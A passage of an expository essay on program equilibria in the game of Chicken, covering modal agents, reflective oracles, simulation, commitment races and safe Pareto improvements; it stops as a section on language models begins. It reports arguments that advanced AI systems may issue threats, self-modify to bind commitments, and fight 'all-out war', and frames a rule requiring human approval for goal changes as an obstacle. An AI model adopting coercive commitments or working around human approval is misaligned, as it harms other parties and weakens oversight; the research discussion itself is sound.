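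FairBot also swerves against SwerveBot, when it could win by going Straight. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot corrects the same fault in the Prisoner's Dilemma by adding a second test. In Chicken, PrudentBot would swerve only if it could prove that the other program swerves against it and, from stronger axioms, that the other program goes Straight against NerveBot. PrudentBot would therefore swerve against itself and FairBot, but go Straight against SwerveBot.

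(The phrase "playing chicken with the universe", which Benson-Tilsen (2014) discusses in *UDT with Known Search Order*, refers to something unrelated to this game, a device that guards a program against misleading proofs about its own choices by having it take any action that it proves it won't take.)

### Rolling the die before or after

Programs such as FairBot are called modal agents, after the modal logic used to describe them. Their moves depend only on what they can prove about how other programs behave. Mennen (2017), in *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, found that some games have no equilibrium if modal agents are deterministic.

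His example is matching pennies. Suppose Row chooses his agent at random from as long a list as he likes. Some finite group of agents accounts for at least 99% of his choices, and Column can submit a single agent that beats every member of that group. To find it, she works out what the agents do at successive levels of reasoning about what is provable. Each agent changes its move only finitely many times as the levels go up, so beyond some level none of them changes again. Her agent reasons beyond that level and plays the winning reply to each. Row can do the same to her, so an equilibrium would have to give both players a near-certain win, which is impossible.

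The problem disappears if the agents themselves can randomise. Each player can submit an agent that ignores its opponent and shows heads half the time, and neither can do better. Mennen proves that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium with such agents, provided the payoffs are numbers the agents can handle exactly.

Chicken has pure equilibria, so it has an equilibrium even when the agents are deterministic. But its mixed equilibrium depends on the same distinction between randomizing before and after the programs read each other. Suppose Row rolls a ten-sided die, then submits NerveBot if it lands on 1 and SwerveBot otherwise. Column submits CarefulBot, which identifies the opposing program and makes the opposite move. Column expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, and Row expects −0.8. If Row's program instead rolls the die after the programs have read each other,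 Column's program can determine only the odds. Going Straight and swerving are then each worth −0.1 to Column, as in ordinary Chicken.

Mennen also shows that players can produce any joint lottery through their choice of modal agents. One player picks an agent at random, and the others submit agents whose moves depend on its behaviour. This arrangement isn't necessarily an equilibrium, since another player may be able to submit an agent that exploits it.

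Mennen does find an equilibrium of this kind for a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players do best by taking turns at defecting alone. But the players have to draw from a list of agents with no limit on their complexity. The lottery with a bit in each text is much simpler because those programs can compare texts directly, while modal agents can only reason about behaviour. Mennen leaves open whether every game with randomising modal agents has an equilibrium that the players couldn't all improve on.

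### Programs that see only part of each other

So far each program has had the other's complete text. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) considers programs that know less. In its model, a program receives a belief about which program its opponent has submitted. The belief may identify that program exactly, or it may be the same whatever the opponent submits. In the second case, a player's program cannot influence the opponent's move, so choosing a program amounts to choosing Swerve or Straight in the ordinary game.

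The same thing can happen when the programs do learn something. Suppose each player can always replace a program with another that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the pure program equilibria then have exactly the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the ordinary game.

In Chicken, this rules out an equilibrium in which both players swerve. Suppose the players can only test each other's programs on a few sample opponents before the game. Column can submit a program that swerves in every test but goes Straight in the actual game. If Row's program swerves because of the test results, he gets 1 instead of 0. The outcomes in which one player goes Straight and the other swerves are still equilibria even if neither program can read the other's code, because one program can always go Straight and the other can always swerve.

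## Programs that predict each other's random choices

Two deterministic programs playing matching pennies cannot both be able to predict any opponent perfectly, because whichever one predicted a loss would change its move. The same is true in Chicken if the two programs have the same text and each does the opposite of what it predicts the other will do.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) argue in *Reflective Oracles* that the difficulty in having programs predict each other comes from assuming that a player can work out an opponent's action from its source code. If two programs each run the other, neither finishes. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program ever stops, doesn't solve this, because it makes ordinary programs predictable but not, in general, programs that use such an oracle themselves.

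### An oracle that may answer at random

Their solution is a different imaginary device, which they call a reflective oracle. A machine can ask it whether some machine outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The question may concern a machine that uses the same oracle, or even the machine that is asking. The oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is above p, it always answers yes.
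- If the probability is below p, it always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

The odds for a given question are fixed, but each answer is independent of the others, even when two machines ask the same question.

The third rule matters for a machine that queries the oracle on whether its own output is more than 50% likely to be 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the third rule then allows a random answer. The two perfect predictors in matching pennies can avoid a contradiction in the same way, by each showing heads half the time.

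Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point argument like Nash's to prove that one oracle can follow these rules for every machine at once. They start with two infinite lists, one of the oracle's probability of answering yes to each question and one of each machine's probability of outputting 1, and then revise both. The probability of a yes becomes 1 if the machine's listed probability is above p, 0 if it is below, and anything from 0 to 1 if it is equal. A machine's new probability is calculated by looking one step ahead in its run. If the next step is a fair coin toss, for example, the new probability is the average of the listed probabilities for the two states that could follow. If the next step is a question to the oracle, the average is weighted by the listed probability of a yes.

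Lists that this revision can leave unchanged describe a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such lists exist. The theorem requires the permitted revisions of any pair of lists to form a set without gaps, so the oracle must be free to choose any odds at the boundary.

### Chicken with a shared oracle

With such an oracle, a driver who follows CDT can be a very short program. It needs to find out whether going Straight has a higher expected payoff than swerving, so it asks about a second machine, which compares the two. With the standard payoffs, this comparison machine outputs 1 with probability

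½ + (expected payoff of Straight − expected payoff of Swerve) / 22.

(The 22 keeps the result between 0 and 1.) The driver uses the comparison machine to check whether this probability is greater than ½, then goes Straight if it gets a yes and swerves if it gets a no. The machine has to run the other driver's program to estimate the payoffs, but this doesn't cause an endless loop, because that program only makes one query and acts on the answer.

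Suppose both drivers have the same text, so they ask the same question, and let x be the probability of a yes. Each driver then goes Straight with probability x. Going Straight is worth 1 − 11x and swerving is worth −x, so the comparison machine outputs 1 with probability

½ + (1 − 10x) / 22.

If x were below 10%, this would be above ½, and the oracle would always have to answer yes, making x 100%. If x were above 10%, the oracle would always have to answer no, making x zero. So x must be 10%. The two answers are independent, so the drivers play the mixed equilibrium, as two strangers might. The same argument gives 25% with the high-prize payoffs.

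This gives a new explanation of why an indifferent driver would mix in the right proportions. Each program takes the better act when there is one, and when the acts tie, either answer from the oracle is correct. Neither program tosses a coin or aims at 10%. But this doesn't explain where the right odds come from, since the oracle has them by definition. Fallenstein and colleagues compare the oracle's rules with ratifiable choice, and a CDT driver's deliberation also settled at 10% against an opponent who matched her.

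The programs still do worse than exact copies that follow FDT, which would both swerve.

### What the oracle has settled

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the probabilities of the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle follows its rules in answering the players' questions. For these questions, the rules amount to the definition of a best response. Every Nash equilibrium of the game also has some reflective oracle that produces it.

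In Chicken, if both programs ask the oracle the same question, only the mixed equilibrium is possible. If the programs differ, even by one unused line, their questions differ too, and the oracle may answer them with different odds. It could always answer yes to Row and no to Column, or the reverse. Both answers would be true in either case, because Straight is better against a driver who always swerves but not against one who always goes straight.

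So the theory explains how the programs can play an equilibrium by assuming that one has already been chosen. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the oracle as selecting a "commonly-known fixed point". Like a traffic light, the oracle selects an equilibrium for both drivers, but its odds never change and its answers are independent. It can therefore favour the same driver every time or leave both to play mixed strategies, but it can't make them take turns.

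### Approximating the oracle

A single game of Chicken doesn't require an oracle, because anyone can work out the answer to the one question that matters. But no program can compute an oracle that covers every machine. Suppose one could. Another machine could then use that program to calculate the probability that the oracle answers yes when asked whether this same machine is more than 50% likely to output 1. It could then output 0 if the probability is above a half and 1 otherwise. Since the machine involves no chance, the oracle would have to give a definite answer, but the machine's output would make that answer false.

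*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows that a program can approximate a reflective oracle. The program produces provisional probabilities that converge to the right ones, though nobody can tell when they are close enough. At stage k, it covers only the first k questions on a list of all possible questions, allows only probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ, and runs each machine for at most k steps. With these limits, the program can check whether a set of probabilities breaks the rules so far. If the set passes, the program tries to extend it to the next stage, and if no extension works, it goes back and tries another set. Each stage has finitely many options, so the program revises its choice for any stage only finitely often.

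Different searches may find different oracles, which could cause a crash in Chicken. Suppose Row's program relies on an oracle under which Row wins, and Column's relies on one under which Column wins. Both drivers then go Straight, even though each oracle follows the rules. Wyeth and colleagues concede that it is hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle. They suggest, more speculatively, that the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

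### Learning to predict the other driver

Suppose the programs can't read each other but play the same game over and over. Each starts with a probability for every strategy the other might be using and updates these probabilities as it observes the other's moves. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if their starting probabilities contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other actually uses.

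The condition is hard to meet because a player's best strategy depends on her beliefs and is often more complicated than any strategy she considered for her opponent. Leike and colleagues describe a small set of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that avoids this problem. Each strategy cooperates until a fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies she faces, her best reply is also one of them. But if she also considers tit for tat, her best reply may fall outside the set. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that always contains the best replies.

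In 2016, Leike and colleagues proposed the set of all strategies that a machine with a given reflective oracle can carry out. It includes all computable strategies, and also the best replies to beliefs about the set, because the oracle lets a machine predict others as powerful as itself. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, write that the paper didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one.

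In repeated matching pennies between players who care almost only about the current round, their result implies that play approaches 50–50, though neither player sets out to randomise. The result is less informative about repeated Chicken, because one driver winning every round, the two taking turns, and both continuing to mix are all Nash equilibria.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that such learning fails if the payoffs include a small random amount drawn from a continuous range. The players then almost never face an exact tie between acts, so they don't randomise, and in matching pennies a predictable player can be exploited. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set-up doesn't allow arbitrary amounts of this kind, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two acts exactly equal in value. This meets the objection, but it again relies on the oracle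 to create the tie.

Learning can also fail when players don't know what game they are in. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always shows heads. The player who wants a match wins two thirds of the time. The other could win every round, but never changes its routine because it is nearly certain that any change would leave it with nothing from then on. Players avoid this problem with Thompson sampling. Each player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts on it for a while and then picks again. The random picks lead the players to explore enough to converge to an approximate equilibrium.

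### Can the reader see the dice?

A reflective oracle reveals the probabilities of another machine's random choices, but not which choice it will make next. Someone who reads a real program may be able to predict the choices themselves, because computers often produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed. A reader who has both the code and the seed can calculate every number in advance.

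*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a player who can give up some payoff to simulate an opponent's robot before the game. Suppose the robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal odds. If the simulation predicts the robot's random choice, the simulator wins every time. Otherwise, the simulator learns only that the odds are equal, which doesn't help it choose a move.

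In the main example of *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000, and if it defects, it steals her money. Alice refuses to lend if she can't simulate the robot. In a version where simulation reveals the outcome of the robot's random choices, there is an equilibrium that makes both better off, in which Alice sometimes simulates the robot and sometimes lends without simulating it.

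Simulation doesn't secure cooperation if Alice can't see the dice that Bob's robot rolls. Bob can submit a robot that cooperates only about 83% of the time, which is just enough for Alice to prefer lending to walking away once she has paid for the simulation. At that rate she can't earn back the cost of the simulation, so she doesn't buy it, and Bob has no reason to cooperate. But hiding the dice can help when Bob has to protect his profits with a random password. If Alice could see the dice when she simulated him, she could steal the profits, so he would refuse to deal with her.

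Chicken is affected differently. Suppose Column submits a program that goes Straight 10% of the time, and Row can read it before he moves, which reduces his payoff by k. If Row can also see the dice, it is as if Column had rolled them before the programs read each other. Row then expects 0.8 − k if he reads and −0.1 if he doesn't, so he should read whenever k is below 0.9. When he does, Column's mix becomes a visible pure move, usually the losing move Swerve, so the old mixed equilibrium disappears.

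The mixed equilibrium that replaces it is much worse for Column. Suppose Row reads with probability s and otherwise goes Straight without looking. Column gets −1 by swerving either way, and expects s − 10(1 − s) by going Straight. These payoffs are equal when s is 9/11, or about 82%. Row is willing to mix only if Column goes Straight with probability k/9, where k is the payoff Row gives up by reading. If k is 0.09, Column goes Straight 1% of the time, and Row expects 0.89 while Column expects −1.

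Column can still win, because both pure equilibria remain. If Row is sure that Column's program always goes Straight, he swerves without inspecting it. Being readable therefore helps Column only if Row already expects her to go Straight.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the dice are hidden, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, because Row won't pay to learn odds he already expects. Chicken also gains no equilibrium in which Row pays to read Column's program. He would pay only if Column sometimes submitted a program so likely to go Straight that Row should swerve, and sometimes one so unlikely to go Straight that Row should do so himself. But Column could then do better by always submitting a program that goes Straight just over 10% of the time. This program does as well as some mixture of the other two when Row doesn't read it, and better when he does, because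 he then always swerves.

### Watching the same simulation

So far only Row has looked, but in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik and colleagues let both players watch a simulation of their game before they move. The simulated players also watch a simulation before moving, and so on. At each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device won't run another simulation and the players there must move at once. Only the real players' moves affect the payoffs, but no player can tell whether she is real. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setup is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game.

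The players see the random outcomes in the simulations but can't see their own in advance. They also see how many simulations ran, and because this number is random, they can use it as a traffic light. In high-prize Chicken, Row could go Straight after an even number (including zero) and Column after an odd one, and neither could gain by deviating from this rule. Even numbers come up about 50.25% of the time, so Row expects about 1.01 and Column about 0.99, almost exactly what a fair light would give them. They would still have to agree beforehand who goes Straight on even numbers.

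## Two agents who each try to commit before the other

Players who watch the same simulations still have to agree beforehand on who goes Straight. If they can't agree, each can try to decide it alone by committing to Straight first, like a driver who throws away the steering wheel in full view of the other. If both commit before either notices the other's commitment, they crash.

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that advanced AI systems could get into serious trouble this way. His argument concerns consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose acts only for their expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. He calls them both "bullies" and "cowards" because they make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats whoever makes them. A concern for reputation can restrain them,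 but he doubts it always will when the stakes are high.

Each agent learns about the other in the course of its own thinking, and gives way to any commitment it has learned of by the time it chooses. Row therefore comes first in this race if Column learns of his commitment before she makes her own. She might even predict it before he makes it, so coming first doesn't depend on who commits earlier in time.

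Better prediction makes the race to commit worse. Row gains by committing to Straight early only if Column can work out that he has done so. But if Row discovers that Column has already settled on Straight, he will swerve, so he has a reason to commit before thinking much about her. Column has the same reason to commit before thinking much about him. Kokotajlo points out that they would do better collectively if both learned more before committing.

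He considers the objection that a clever agent would see the danger and choose a better commitment. He answers that the race affects when an agent commits, so it may commit before it is clever in the ways that matter. He also considers the objection that ruinous threats are rare among people. He replies that a program could bind itself permanently just by altering its own code, and could prove this more easily than a person could. He isn't certain that the problem is big.

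### What each chance to commit costs

An earlier section showed that adding one chance to go Straight before an ordinary game of Chicken doubles each driver's expected loss in the mixed equilibrium. A race to commit may offer many such chances, since an agent could commit at any point in its thinking.

Suppose the drivers can see after each chance whether the other has committed. Let V be what each expects if both wait, and p the probability that each commits. Committing is then worth 1 − 11p. Waiting is worth −p + (1 − p)V, because a driver who waits will swerve if the other has committed. The two are equal when

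p = (1 − V) / (10 − V).

With V at −0.1, p is 10.9% and each driver's expected payoff is −0.198. If the drivers have an even earlier chance to commit, −0.198 becomes the new V, and the same calculation applies again.

| Chances to commit before the game | Each commits at the first chance | Crash, in total | Each driver expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 1% | −0.1 |
| 1 | 10.9% | 2.0% | −0.20 |
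| 2 | 11.7% | 2.9% | −0.29 |
| 5 | 14.0% | 5.4% | −0.54 |
| 10 | 16.4% | 8.0% | −0.80 |
| No limit | 18.2% | 10% | −1 |

As the number of chances grows, each driver's expected payoff approaches −1, which is what she would get by simply letting the other win. The crashes use up everything there was to gain from the race. (As before, there are also equilibria in which one driver commits at the first chance and the other always waits.)

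These figures assume that each driver correctly estimates how often the other commits. Agents that rush to commit while they know little could easily do worse.

### A policy chosen before the news

A driver who uses UDT follows the policy that looked best before she observed anything. If that policy is to go Straight regardless, learning of Row's commitment won't change her mind, and if he can foresee this, he gains nothing by committing. But Kokotajlo observes that becoming updateless is like making a whole set of commitments at once, so agents still have a strong incentive to do it as early as possible.

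A driver who follows UDT and meets her copy can choose the policy that works best when both follow it. Against anyone else, the best policy depends on her prior, the probabilities she started with. Suppose Column thinks that 95% of the drivers she might meet will find out her policy and respond to it, while the other 5% have committed to Straight. Always going Straight is then worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 to her, more than the 0 she would get if both swerved. If Row has the same prior, he adopts the same policy and they crash.

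She could add an exception to her policy: swerve if the other driver has already committed. This raises her payoff by 9 each time she meets one of the 5%, or by 0.45 on average. But some of the drivers who would have swerved may notice the exception and commit in order to exploit it. Each of them turns her win into a loss, which lowers her payoff by 2. If more than about 24% of the responsive drivers would do this, she is better off without the exception. She has to estimate that percentage before she meets any of them.

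In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) points out that any two updateless agents who refuse to let each other's demands influence their own are back in simultaneous Chicken. Each then has a reason to go Straight to the extent that it expects the other to swerve, and they need not start from the same prior.

A driver who follows UDT can safely look at whatever she likes, because her policy already determines how she will react. The difficulty comes earlier, when she chooses the policy. An ideal reasoner would see all the implications of her prior at once, but a real one has to work them out, and some of them concern what Row has probably committed to. If she lets these conclusions shape her policy, Row can gain by having committed first, but if she ignores them, she chooses her policy knowing less. She can't learn everything and then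 decide which parts to use, because that decision would depend on what she had learned.

Under a proposal called open-minded updatelessness, an agent who discovers a possibility she had never thought of asks what a wiser version of her past self would have wanted to commit to, and does that. DiGiovanni accepts that this would prevent some blunders, such as a clash that happens only because one side had never considered the other's idea of a fair bargain. But it wouldn't help two drivers who had each considered everything relevant and were still 95% confident that the other would respond.

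A commenter on DiGiovanni's post suggested that his argument is self-defeating. The commenter reasoned that if CDT agents would gain by committing to act like followers of "logical" decision theories (the family that includes FDT and UDT), then surely those theories have an advantage. DiGiovanni replied that the gain comes from being an agent that others treat better after observing it. That gives no reason for restraint towards an opponent who commits without having observed anything.

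The commenter also pointed out that an agent might moderate its demands because it can read the other's code, or because it expects most agents to reject anything grossly unfair. DiGiovanni agreed that both are important possibilities. But an agent committed to a high demand can hope that others will reason this way about its code and moderate their own demands.

### Giving way ten times in eleven

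A driver who faces a committed opponent can give way sometimes, rather than always or never. DiGiovanni discusses a popular proposal that an agent should make a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He associates this proposal with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others.

In standard Chicken, suppose that the fair outcome is for both drivers to swerve, but Column visibly commits to Straight. If Row replies by going Straight with probability q, she expects

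(1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q.

If q is at least 1/11, this is no more than the 0 she would have had from mutual swerving. Row can therefore make her commitment unprofitable and still give way ten times in eleven. (At exactly 1/11 she is indifferent, so he should go Straight a little more often than that.)

Row's expected payoff is −(1 − q) − 10q, or −1 − 9q. When q is 1/11, that is about −1.82, compared with −1 if he always gives way and −10 if he never does. Once Column has committed, resisting only hurts Row, so the policy is worth having only if it deters enough drivers from committing.

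Suppose a share d of the drivers he meets would commit only if it paid, and would otherwise swerve along with him. The rest commit to Straight whatever he does. His options are then worth:

- Always give way: −1, since every driver commits
- Never give way: −10(1 − d)
- Go Straight one time in eleven: −1.82(1 − d)

Never giving way is better than always giving way only if d is above 90%. Resisting at random is better than always giving way if d is above 45%, because a driver who does this deters the same drivers and crashes far less often into the others. If the drivers he deters would fall back on the mixed equilibrium instead of mutual swerving, he has to go Straight at least 10% of the time, and d must be above 50%.

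This improves on stubbornness, but a bully can use it just as well. Suppose Row will see Column's move before he makes his own, and announces that he will go Straight if she swerves, and with probability 2/11 if she goes Straight. She then expects −1 whatever she does, so slightly more resistance would make her prefer to swerve. If the responsive drivers swerve, this policy is worth d − 2.64(1 − d) to Row, which beats both giving way and fair resistance when d is above 45%. So the prior that makes it worth resisting threats also makes it worth issuing them, unless the other drivers resist too.

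DiGiovanni objects that the fair proposal solves the problem only if almost every agent adopts it, or if Column chooses her policy as a best response to Row's. He sees little reason to rely on either condition. Agents in an important dispute may share a decision theory and still differ in what they believe, which evidence stands out to them and how they simplify the calculation. Row doesn't choose his policy as a best response to Column's, because that would let her exploit him, so he can't be very confident that she will choose hers as a best response to his.

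### Two ideas of what is fair

Kokotajlo gives an example in which neither side means to bully the other. Two AI systems think briefly about commitment races, and each resolves to punish bullies heavily. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

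The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are two standard formulas for a fair bargain. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose Row and Column are dividing a pie, and neither gets any if they can't agree. Each values pie in proportion to its size, except that Column has no use for more than half of it. The Nash solution gives each of them half. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Row two thirds and Column one third, because each then gets two thirds of what they could have used.

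If Row demands two thirds of the pie and Column always refuses, both get nothing. If her chance of refusing instead rises with his demand, she accepts this one three times in four (or very slightly less). Row then averages half the pie, which is what she thinks he deserves. Column gets a third of the pie three times in four, so she averages a quarter. The disagreement wastes a quarter of the pie on average instead of all of it.

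That is a good result for two sides with different principles, but the waste doesn't go away by itself. Column's refusals deter people who exaggerate what is fair to get more, but Row isn't exaggerating. If he sticks to his principle, they will waste a quarter of the pie on average. If Column instead demands half, Row accepts only two times in three, because he thinks she deserves a third, and they waste a third of the pie on average.

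They might reduce the waste by changing their idea of fairness after enough refusals. But if Row knows that Column does this, Row has a reason to refuse more often than his principle requires.

DiGiovanni also examines Yudkowsky's proposed procedure for such disputes. Each side starts with the bargain it considers fair, then offers a series of others, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. In Yudkowsky's example, the payoffs go from 100 each to 98 and 99, then to 96 and 98. The two series should meet at a bargain that wastes a little but avoids a fight, and neither side gains by exaggerating what it considers fair.

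However, both sides have to take part in the procedure. A side that expects its opponent to back down anyway may prefer to stay out. It may also fear that the opponent will demand more once the worst outcome is ruled out. The opponent could promise not to, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if the first side had refused the procedure.

### Conditions and delays

A commitment can also depend on what the other side has committed to. In Chicken, a driver could commit to swerve if the other driver committed first, and to go Straight otherwise. If both drivers make this commitment and can tell who was first, they can't crash.

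But a commitment may take time to become visible. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems.) Each system can verify the other's action only after a delay, so both may lock in their demands before either sees that they conflict. Two drivers with the conditional commitment could crash in the same way, because neither would have seen an earlier commitment.

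A waiting period would help. Suppose a public register records when each driver commits, and commitments become binding only after a minute. Row registers Straight, and a second later Column does too, before she has seen his entry. During the minute, both learn that Row registered first. The register allows only the later driver to make her final decision depend on the other's, so Column can promise to withdraw her commitment if Row doesn't withdraw his.

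The time on the register then works like a traffic light, with the same limits. Column should withdraw even if she has very little confidence that Row will stand firm, but with the standard payoffs Row should stand firm only if he is at least 90% sure that Column will withdraw.

Such a register would need awkward rules. The drivers would have to keep their final decisions secret until the minute was up, or they would race to announce those decisions instead. A driver with a reputation for never withdrawing might still win from second place. Most importantly, the drivers must have no other way to commit, because a driver who can still throw out her steering wheel can ignore the register. Each driver might accept the register if everyone else used it, but those who can commit fastest elsewhere have the least reason to join.

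### Softening the crash without changing the game

Registers and rules of fairness both try to settle who gives way. Another approach leaves that question alone and reduces the damage when neither side does. A safe Pareto improvement, as DiGiovanni informally defines it, is a change to the way agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. (Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it benefits someone and harms nobody.)

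Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished 2016 work by Caspar Oesterheld. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later developed a formal theory for people who delegate a game to representatives and can't assign probabilities to how the representatives will play.

Suppose the owners of two self-driving cars fit them with soft bumpers, so that a crash gives each owner a payoff of −5 instead of −10, but instruct the cars to drive exactly as if it were still −10. If each car goes Straight 10% of the time, each owner's expected payoff rises from −0.1 to −0.05. The owners don't need to calculate this to know that the bumpers can only help, because they make crashes less harmful and change nothing else.

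The instruction is essential because, if the cars took the bumpers into account, they would go Straight 20% of the time in the mixed equilibrium and crash 4% of the time. Each owner's expected payoff would be −0.2, twice the loss without bumpers. This is the earlier result about deadlier crashes in reverse.

One of the agenda's two main examples is a simulated conflict, in which the agents bargain as they would have anyway, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The other is a surrogate goal, a term Tobias Baumann coined in a 2017 blog post. An agent gives its successor a new goal, which the successor cares about slightly more than the original, so that anyone who wants to threaten the successor will threaten the new goal.

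For instance, an owner might make her car dislike a purple light on its dashboard slightly more than it dislikes a crash. A bully would then do best to threaten it with the light. If the car refused and the bully carried out the threat, nobody would be hurt. But if the car gives in to threats about the light more readily than it used to give in to threats of a crash, its owner will have made it easier to exploit.

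Agents might refuse such a change even if they would all gain from it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study this problem in games such as Chicken, for players who do have probabilistic beliefs about each other. They let programs that fail to coordinate renegotiate the outcome. According to DiGiovanni's agenda, each player will want to take part under certain assumptions, and none ends up worse off than if she had given in completely.

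In standard Chicken, a driver who gives in completely gets −1, so renegotiation would replace the crash with an outcome no worse than −1 for each driver. But a driver who could rely on that would have nothing to lose by going Straight. If both drivers always went Straight for this reason, and renegotiation gave them only the minimum, each would get −1, ten times the loss in the mixed equilibrium, even though they would never crash.

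Drivers should therefore accept the arrangement only from others who won't go Straight more often because of it. The agenda describes two possible ways to make this precise. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other had declined to take part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other would decline.

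Suppose a driver goes Straight 20% of the time against everyone, because she expects most people to have joined. She satisfies the first condition, since her behaviour doesn't depend on whether her opponent has joined. But she violates the second if she would have gone Straight only 10% of the time had she known he hadn't joined. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the second condition is necessary. The example suggests that the first condition alone isn't enough to stop drivers in general from becoming more aggressive.

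Two sides might also insist on different safe Pareto improvements, which would bring back the original dispute in a milder form. The existing results assume that each agent can verify how the other's commitment would have responded to commitments that nobody made. Promises are easier to enforce if others can check them afterwards, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study safe Pareto improvements based on such promises in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. They find that deciding whether one exists is computationally easy in some cases and hard in others.

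The approach doesn't entirely avoid the race to commit first, since a surrogate goal may work only if an agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. DiGiovanni thinks capable AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help, but he worries that the systems or their developers could accidentally rule these improvements out. For example, developers might forbid a system to change its goals without human approval. The system then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if no human could be reached during a conflict.

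### Would more capable agents find this easy?

A commenter on DiGiovanni's 2023 post asked why anyone should work on these problems now, when future AI systems should be better at them. DiGiovanni replied that people might build bad commitments into early systems, and that an agent can be very good at other problems without being good at this one. He also argues that greater ability helps with problems that come from nature, but that in a bargaining problem the opponent may have become more able too. He still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases.

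The online post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is more confident, at least in its title (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). It argues that there is no real time pressure, because an agent can think about its commitment for as long as it likes, provided that it commits before it simulates the other agent. Thought experiments about these races often feature an agent as simple as a rock with an ultimatum written on it, so everyone else has to comply. According to the post, real agents like this are either too stupid to have any power or built by cleverer agents, who are the true opponents.

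The post also suggests a way to limit the damage when demands conflict only slightly. Two agents each commit to a share of a pie without looking at the other's demand. If each demands 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%. Each then destroys another half a point for every point its own share falls below 51%. This extra punishment deters agents from gambling on large demands. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope of meeting a pushover, and would still keep 49% if it met a firm opponent.

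The two punishments feed on each other until each side has a share x that satisfies

x = 49 − (51 − x)/2,

which gives 47%. If both demand D%, the same rule leaves each of them with 200 − 3D. They lose three points each for every point by which their demands exceed a half. With demands of 55% each keeps 35%, and with the 60% demands in DiGiovanni's example each keeps 20%. With demands of two thirds, they destroy the whole pie. So the rule works well if the agents have guessed each other's demands closely, as the post expects superintelligent agents to do, but it does little for agents with very different priors.

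In a note of 13 April 2025, the author gave the solution only a 75% chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately while it was still deciding. In another note three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw.

The flaw is that every agent seems to have reason to make an exception and give in to a rock that became a rock without knowing about the exception. This saves the agent from pointless fights, and it doesn't reward anyone for deliberately exploiting the exception, since agents that knew about it are excluded. But if agents in general make this exception, an agent that turns itself into a rock without thinking wins, so agents again have reason to race to commit first.

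Before the author described this flaw, a commenter had given a different reason to expect fair outcomes, namely that refusing a rock's ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If unfair agents often turn themselves into rocks and hide their origins, others will learn to suspect and refuse all rocks, and the trick will stop working. When describing the flaw, the author conceded that this might be the better account. But this account requires refusals to influence an agent that may be too simple to simulate those who refuse. In standard Chicken, a driver who goes Straight one time in eleven against rocks needs her refusals to influence at least 45% of the drivers she meets.

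## Language models that play Chicken

Arguments about commitment races mostly involve imaginary agents, but researchers have made language models play Chicken and similar games. A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece at random from probabilities it learned from large amounts of writing. It can give different answers to the same question, so it might seem well suited to playing a mixed strategy.

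To play a mixed strategy, a model has to work out how often to take each action and then choose each action that often. Foster tested these two abilities separately.

### Choosing the odds

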